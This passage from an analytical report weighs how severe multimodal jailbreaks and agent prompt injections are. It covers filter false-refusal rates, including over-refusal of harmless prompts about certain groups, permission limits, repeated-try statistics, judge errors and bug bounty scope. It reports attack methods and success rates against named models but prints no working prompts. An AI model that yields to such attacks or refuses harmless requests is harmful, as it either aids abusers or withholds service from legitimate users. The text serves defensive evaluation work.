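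AdaShield had the lowest average attack success rate, but it reduced accuracy on 455 spoken general-knowledge questions by as much as 6.3%. The filters had little effect on accuracy, but this is weak evidence about false refusals, because answers to general-knowledge questions rarely contain anything a safety filter would block.

#### Computing cost and blind spots

The time a filter adds depends on its design. Zhang and colleagues measured two systems that check a model's answer and then correct it or generate another. One added about 8.8 seconds per request and the other about 7. A small classifier that only approves or blocks answers should take much less time, though the operator still has to run it on every answer.

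Two developers' results leave it unclear how much output filters contribute. Anthropic tested all of its browser extension's safeguards together, while OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra measured only the model's own resistance.

Some harm isn't visible in the answer. If an attacker has swayed a hiring model with a false endorsement, the output may be only the wrong applicant's name. An attacker can also split a dangerous project into questions whose answers are each harmless on their own. A filter would need to see the whole conversation to detect this, and it would still miss questions spread across several accounts.

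Filtering an agent's actions poses a similar problem, because a filter that receives only the command can't determine whether it came from the user or an attacker.

### What a 1% false-refusal rate means

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter blocks the answers to 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones:

harmful requests blocked = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

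harmless requests blocked = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

share of blocks that are mistakes = 9,990 ÷ (950 + 9,990) ≈ 91%

The filter blocks most harmful requests, but about ten of every eleven people it blocks have done nothing wrong. Reducing the false-refusal rate to 0.1% would cut wrongful blocks to 999 a day, still slightly more than half of all blocks. The operator could instead send blocked answers to a slower, more accurate check. Only about 1.1% of requests would need it, so the operator might be able to afford even an expensive check.

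Small tests can't show whether a defence meets this standard. After MMAligner's repair, two models refused none of the harmless image requests, while the other two refused 1.67% and 3.33%. Those figures suggest that the test used about 60 requests per model. A model with a true false-refusal rate of 1% would refuse none of 60 requests about 55% of the time, so zero refusals is weak evidence that the rate is below 1%.

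An average refusal rate can also hide which users are refused most. Al Hasan and Biswas found that some models refuse many harmless prompts about particular groups, so a service with a low overall rate could still regularly refuse people who write about their own religion or ethnicity. Retraining only on attacks that name minority groups could make this worse, which is another reason to include harmless prompts about the same groups in the training data.

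### Limits on what an agent may do

Permission limits apply after the model chooses an action but before the computer carries it out. An operator can give an agent read-only access to files, keep it out of the user's signed-in accounts, or require confirmation before it sends anything. Ordinary software can enforce these rules, so an instruction hidden in a web page can mislead the model without changing what the agent is allowed to do.

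A confirmation step might have stopped the calendar theft that Trail of Bits demonstrated on Gemini's command-line assistant. A rule limiting calendar data to approved recipients would have blocked the email carrying the data, even if the user had approved it without reading the prompt.

There is much less evidence on how many attacks such limits prevent. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment and a graphical interface don't isolate the effect of the limits, because the two settings differed in other ways. A fair test would give the same agent the same tasks and attacks, with and without the limits, and count the harmful actions and the unfinished tasks.

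Permission limits don't help when the agent needs to be able to take the harmful action. An assistant that may reply to emails can reveal private information in a reply, and a hiring assistant can recommend the wrong applicant without any special access. A robot car has to be able to move forward, so it needs a separate check, such as a distance sensor that can stop it whatever is written on a sign.

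Tighter limits also make an agent less useful. If it has to ask before every step, the user saves little time and may start approving requests out of habit. Asking only before actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to new recipients, would reduce interruptions, but the agent might still copy private data into a shared document without asking.

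## How severe are these weaknesses?

These weaknesses are most severe when a model can act on someone's behalf, or when many people can easily use an attack against real victims. For someone who only wants a forbidden answer from a chatbot, a picture or a claimed identity often adds little to the text jailbreaks that already work. An attack success rate alone doesn't show this difference, because severity also depends on what the attack adds to existing text attacks, how harmful the output or action is, and how many people could use the attack.

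### How many tries an attack takes

If every try had the same independent chance p of success, an attacker would need 1/p tries on average. For Lee and Seong's fiction-writing attack on GPT-4o, that gives:

no identity term: 1 ÷ 0.460 ≈ 2.2 tries per success

marginalised-group term: 1 ÷ 0.547 ≈ 1.8 tries per success

With the false identity, the attacker needs about one fewer try for every three successes. That is a small gain for someone who can ask again, even if the unequal treatment matters for other reasons.

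Real tries aren't independent, though. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, Azulay and colleagues' coded-picture attack succeeded 15.1% of the time on one try but only 40.9% within five. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this by modeling each request as having its own unknown chance of success. Easier requests tend to succeed early, so the remaining ones are harder than average.

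Two different patterns fit the published figures for Claude. In one, the attack has a 31% chance of success on each try for about 48% of requests and no chance for the rest, so it can never succeed on more than 48%. In the other, the chance of success varies smoothly between requests (following a beta distribution), and the attack succeeds on about 82% of them within 100 tries. Results from a test that stops at five tries therefore don't show how often an attacker would succeed with many more tries.

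Averages over single tries can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two defences on Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model, with 100 tries at each of 100 harmful requests. SAGE, which tells the model to assess a request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of single tries. Llama Guard, the separate classifier, stopped 95.6%. But the attacker got through at least once on 12 of the requests with SAGE and 10 with Llama Guard.

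SAGE let through about 20 of 10,000 tries, spread over 12 requests, while Llama Guard let through about 440, concentrated on 10 requests. The researchers suspect that SAGE is vulnerable to repeated requests because the model makes a new safety decision each time it answers. They recommend a separate check that always gives the same verdict on the same request, though they didn't measure how many harmless requests it would block.

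If an attacker can read the replies and keep trying until one works, it makes sense to count any success in many tries. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as a success only if every try works, which shows whether an attack is reliable. An attacker who hides an instruction in a web page may get only one try per victim, so the single-try success rate matters more. Multiplying that rate by the number of people whose agents visit the page gives an estimate of how many will be affected.

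### What an image adds to text

An image attack should have to beat the best text attack on the same requests, because an attacker can choose either. The table makes this comparison using Azulay and colleagues' results. It gives the success rates, in per cent, of the most successful text attack and the most successful image attack on each model, with repeated tries.

| Model | Best text attack | Best image attack | Difference |
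|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.6 | 45.9 | +6.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 97.5 | +8.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.5 | 14.4 | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 | 86.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 | 87.4 | +2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.0 | 48.6 | +29.6 |

On five of the six models, the best image attack was at most 8.2 points better than the best text attack. On Gemini 3.1 Pro it was far better, but the paper gives no result on that model for text riddles, which were the best text attack on two other models. The comparison also favours images because the researchers tried nine image attacks and only three text attacks, which they chose as counterparts to their own image attacks. Stronger text jailbreaks might remove some of the remaining advantage.

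Images could add risk even on a model where text and image attacks have equal success rates. If each succeeds on 40% of requests, an attacker who tries both could succeed on anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how many requests both attacks succeed on. The published rates don't include that overlap.

An attack that is allowed many tries adds nothing unless it succeeds more often than the unaltered request repeated the same number of times. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers gave models the same unaltered harmful requests many times, and a judge model rated at least one answer successful for 50% of them. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing one try each for plain text and the collage, but their plain-text request is undisguised, which makes it a much weaker baseline than a good text jailbreak.

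Newer models are also still vulnerable to some text jailbreaks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attacks on Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 covering 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most of the attacks, but three judge models confirmed that some succeeded.

### How judge errors change the results

Chen and colleagues' judge model agreed with one person's labels on 80% of 250 answers. They deliberately included many answers near the judge's cut-off between success and failure, so agreement on ordinary answers would probably be higher. Replacing the judge's labels with the person's would have changed the success rates by −3 to +7 percentage points, without reversing the main results.

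Changing the judge model mattered more. On one kind of picture, two judges gave success rates that differed by 18 points. The 27-point gap between plain text and the collage on GPT-4o is larger than that, but the 12-point effect of related scenes on Qwen is smaller, so the size of the Qwen effect may depend on the judge.

Judges can err in opposite directions. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared several with human labels on 596 answers. Two measures describe the errors: precision is the share of answers the judge calls harmful that really are, and recall is the share of harmful answers that it catches. Together they determine the published rate:

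reported success rate = true success rate × recall ÷ precision

A classifier trained for this task had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so a true rate of 30% would appear as 35%. Three general chat models had recalls between 0.06 and 0.65. With a precision of 0.9, which is within their range, the same 30% would appear as anything from 2% to 22%. A gap that large could easily exceed the difference between two attacks.

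Attacks may also produce answers that are unusually hard to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judge models with 6,642 human labels of answers from four open-weight models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance. This overstates the problem for a typical test, because the researchers collected labels only for answers that another judge model had already classified as harmful. This filter excluded most refusals, which are easy to classify.

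Repeated tries make false alarms worse, because testers usually count a request as broken after one apparent success. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent:

chance of at least one false success in 100 harmless answers = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

In practice, false alarms seem to inflate the reported success rates of attacks that rely on repetition. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared several attacks on one small model, and the one that relied most on repetition had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeated requests had a success rate of 100% when a program only looked for refusal phrases, 50% with a judge model and about 42% in an informal manual check.

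Adding more judges only partly solves the problem. Azulay and colleagues' three judges all agreed on 84.3% of answers, and the researchers settled disagreements in favour of the less harmful label. But judge models can make the same mistakes, and in the human audit they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a verdict that people rejected.

### What the attacker learns

A test can count an answer as harmful even when it gives an attacker nothing new. One of the successes that Azulay and colleagues published for GPT-5.2 is a list of tools for collecting email addresses from web pages, including well-known free software. All three judges classed it as full compliance, although a search engine would have produced much the same list.

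Test requests for information that anyone can find make attacks look more harmful than they are. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 requests, but 30 of the answers repeat such information. The attack success rate is 40%, but the attacker gained something on only 10% of requests. A fairer test would compare each answer with what the same person could get from a search engine or an unrestricted model in the same time.

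Many answers are also too vague to use. When Zhang and colleagues regraded the successes in *Depth, Not Breadth*, they counted only answers with specific, usable details. The number of requests, out of 100, on which an attack succeeded fell from 67 to 24 for Llama 3.1, from 22 to 8 for Qwen 2.5 and from 15 to 1 for Gemma 2. These attacks used text, but using an image doesn't guarantee a more useful answer.

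This discount applies much less to abuse than to information. A threatening message does harm when somebody receives it, whether or not similar messages already exist. The same is true of a sexualised picture of a real person, which didn't exist until the model made it.

The value of information obtained from a model led to a dispute between Anthropic and the US government in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government imposed export controls on it and a related model after learning that Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic suspended both models for all users because it couldn't check users' nationality. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write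 the same demonstration. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in calling the jailbreak minor, but its argument is good if the tests were fair. The company also trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That classifier flags harmless coding requests more often, so overestimating a jailbreak's severity also causes problems for ordinary users.

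### Who can use the attack

A rough formula combines the number of attackers with the harm each can do:

added harm ≈ people using the attack × extra successes per person × harm per success

Suppose ten specialists can each compute an altered image that gets them 50 extra harmful answers, while 100,000 people can each get one extra harmful answer by rewording a request. The specialists get 500 extra answers in total and the others get 100,000, so the specialists' attack does more harm overall only if its answers are, on average, more than 200 times as harmful.

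Most of the attacks in these studies need only an ordinary account. Computing pixel changes takes more than that, but people who couldn't make such an image themselves could still use a finished one if it worked on the models they use. The Grok images show why ease of use matters, since making them took only an edit button and a stranger's photograph.

### The dispute over severity

Azulay and colleagues regard image attacks as a serious gap in the safety of deployed systems and want developers to give vision the same priority as text in safety training. Lee and Seong similarly argue that developers need to remove biases about identity that attackers can exploit. Both teams report that commercial models answered harmful requests.

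The view that such attacks add little is mostly implicit in how companies treat jailbreaks, and nobody in these studies argues it directly about images. Anthropic considers a jailbreak minor if weaker models can already do the same thing. Google (2023) similarly excluded harmful answers already available online from its early rules for paying researchers who reported AI flaws. For harmful information, the small advantage of images over text on most models supports this view. The view is less convincing where images clearly do better, as on Gemini 3.1 Pro or in Slovenian and Valencian.

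Others see the main danger in the actions a model can take. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, the rules of a bug bounty for generative AI, separates jailbreaks that affect only a model's output from attacks that make an application read data or take actions without permission. Attacks on agents are largely not comparable to text jailbreaks, because the victim never asked for the harmful action and it may matter little whether the attacker could have found similar information elsewhere.

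#### Will better vision help?

A model has to understand an attack before it can comply:

attack success rate = chance of understanding × chance of complying once it understands

If a model understands half of the attack pictures and complies with 60% of those, the attack succeeds 30% of the time. If better vision raised understanding to 90% and nothing else changed, the attack would succeed 54% of the time. If the model also learned to refuse more often, and complied with only 10% of the pictures it understood, success would fall to 9%.

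Azulay and colleagues worry about the first outcome, but their results contain examples of both. The coded-picture attack succeeded 97.5% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and 14.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hiding a forbidden word behind a harmless one on something like a book cover worked 32.8% of the time on Flash and 48.6% on Pro.

The success rate of the text version of the code also fell sharply, from 89.3% on Flash to 15.1% on Pro, so refusal training or a provider's filter probably explains more of that improvement than better vision does. Flash and Pro are different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of vision, and neither is among the leading models of late 2026. Better perception seems to make safety training more important.

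### Scoring a jailbreak

Security teams usually rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but it works poorly for attacks on models. In an early test, *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) applied CVSS and three similar systems to 56 attacks and found that the scores barely varied between attacks, which makes them little use for deciding what to fix first.

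OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, has extended CVSS to cover AI systems. Version 0.8 of *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, from March 2026, adds factors such as how independently an agent acts and which tools it can use. The same hidden instruction would therefore score higher against an agent that can send email than against a chatbot that can only describe a page.

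Anthropic has drafted a separate scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, running from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the last. It adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to use
- how easily an attacker could find it

A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools scores zero and is not assessed further. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been severe, but it would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

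Anthropic's draft scale handles repetition sensibly by giving jailbreaks that need skilled prompting and many retries a lower score for ease of use. However, it covers only cyber misuse. If applied to other kinds of misuse, it would miss much of the harm in the Grok case. People could already make fake sexual images with other tools, so Grok's gain over those tools might look small, yet the images harmed a great many people. A scale for abuse would have to count victims as well as new capabilities.

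Publishing a method can also raise its score. A public method gets the maximum for how easily attackers can find it, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can get zero. Azulay and colleagues told the affected companies about their attacks before publication, which gives a developer time to respond before that part of the score rises.

### Which flaws companies pay for

Several major bug bounty programmes, which reward outside researchers for reporting flaws, exclude ordinary jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google's rules exclude jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems. Microsoft's rules have listed prompt injections that affect only the attacker as typically ineligible for a reward.

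OpenAI runs a programme for safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It covers prompt injections by a third party that reliably hijack a victim's agent. Problems must be consistently reproducible, potentially cause material harm and have a clear fix, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. The consultancy Gend writes that jailbreaks are outside the programme, particularly if they don't lead to demonstrable harm.

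0DIN accepts jailbreaks as flaws in models. Anthropic also opened a programme for researchers to submit potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. An image jailbreak could therefore qualify for payment from one organisation and be out of scope at another, even with the same measured success rate.

A company may exclude a flaw from its bug bounty without considering it harmless. Jailbreaks are easy to find in large numbers, and a company may prefer to fix them through retraining instead of paying for each one. But excluding them gives outside researchers less reason to report an attack privately.

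### Is unequal protection a security flaw?

A gap between groups fits poorly into these programmes. It appears across thousands of requests, so a researcher may have no single failure to report, and there may be no clear fix other than retraining the model. A researcher reporting even a large and harmful gap would find it hard to meet OpenAI's requirements for reproducibility and a clear remedy.

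Developers' formal risk thresholds are meant for other kinds of harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as updated in April 2025, sets them for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. A model could protect disabled people much less than other groups without coming near any of those thresholds.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats attacks and bias separately. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, its cybersecurity rules cover data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. Its rules on data require providers to look for biases that could lead to discrimination. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also carry out adversarial testing for large-scale risks, but the testing needn't compare how well a model protects different groups.

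Treating bias separately from security flaws makes sense when a bias harms people without anyone exploiting it, but not when an attacker can use it. For example, GPT-4o was much more likely to joke about Black people when the prompt said the speaker was Black, and anyone can type that claim. If the same lie got the model to produce serious abuse, it would bypass a safeguard, which is a security flaw by any ordinary definition. Weak protection for a particular group is harder to classify, because an attacker may gain no more from targeting that group than from targeting another. People in that group still face more abuse, and a severity score based only on the attacker's gain would not count that harm.
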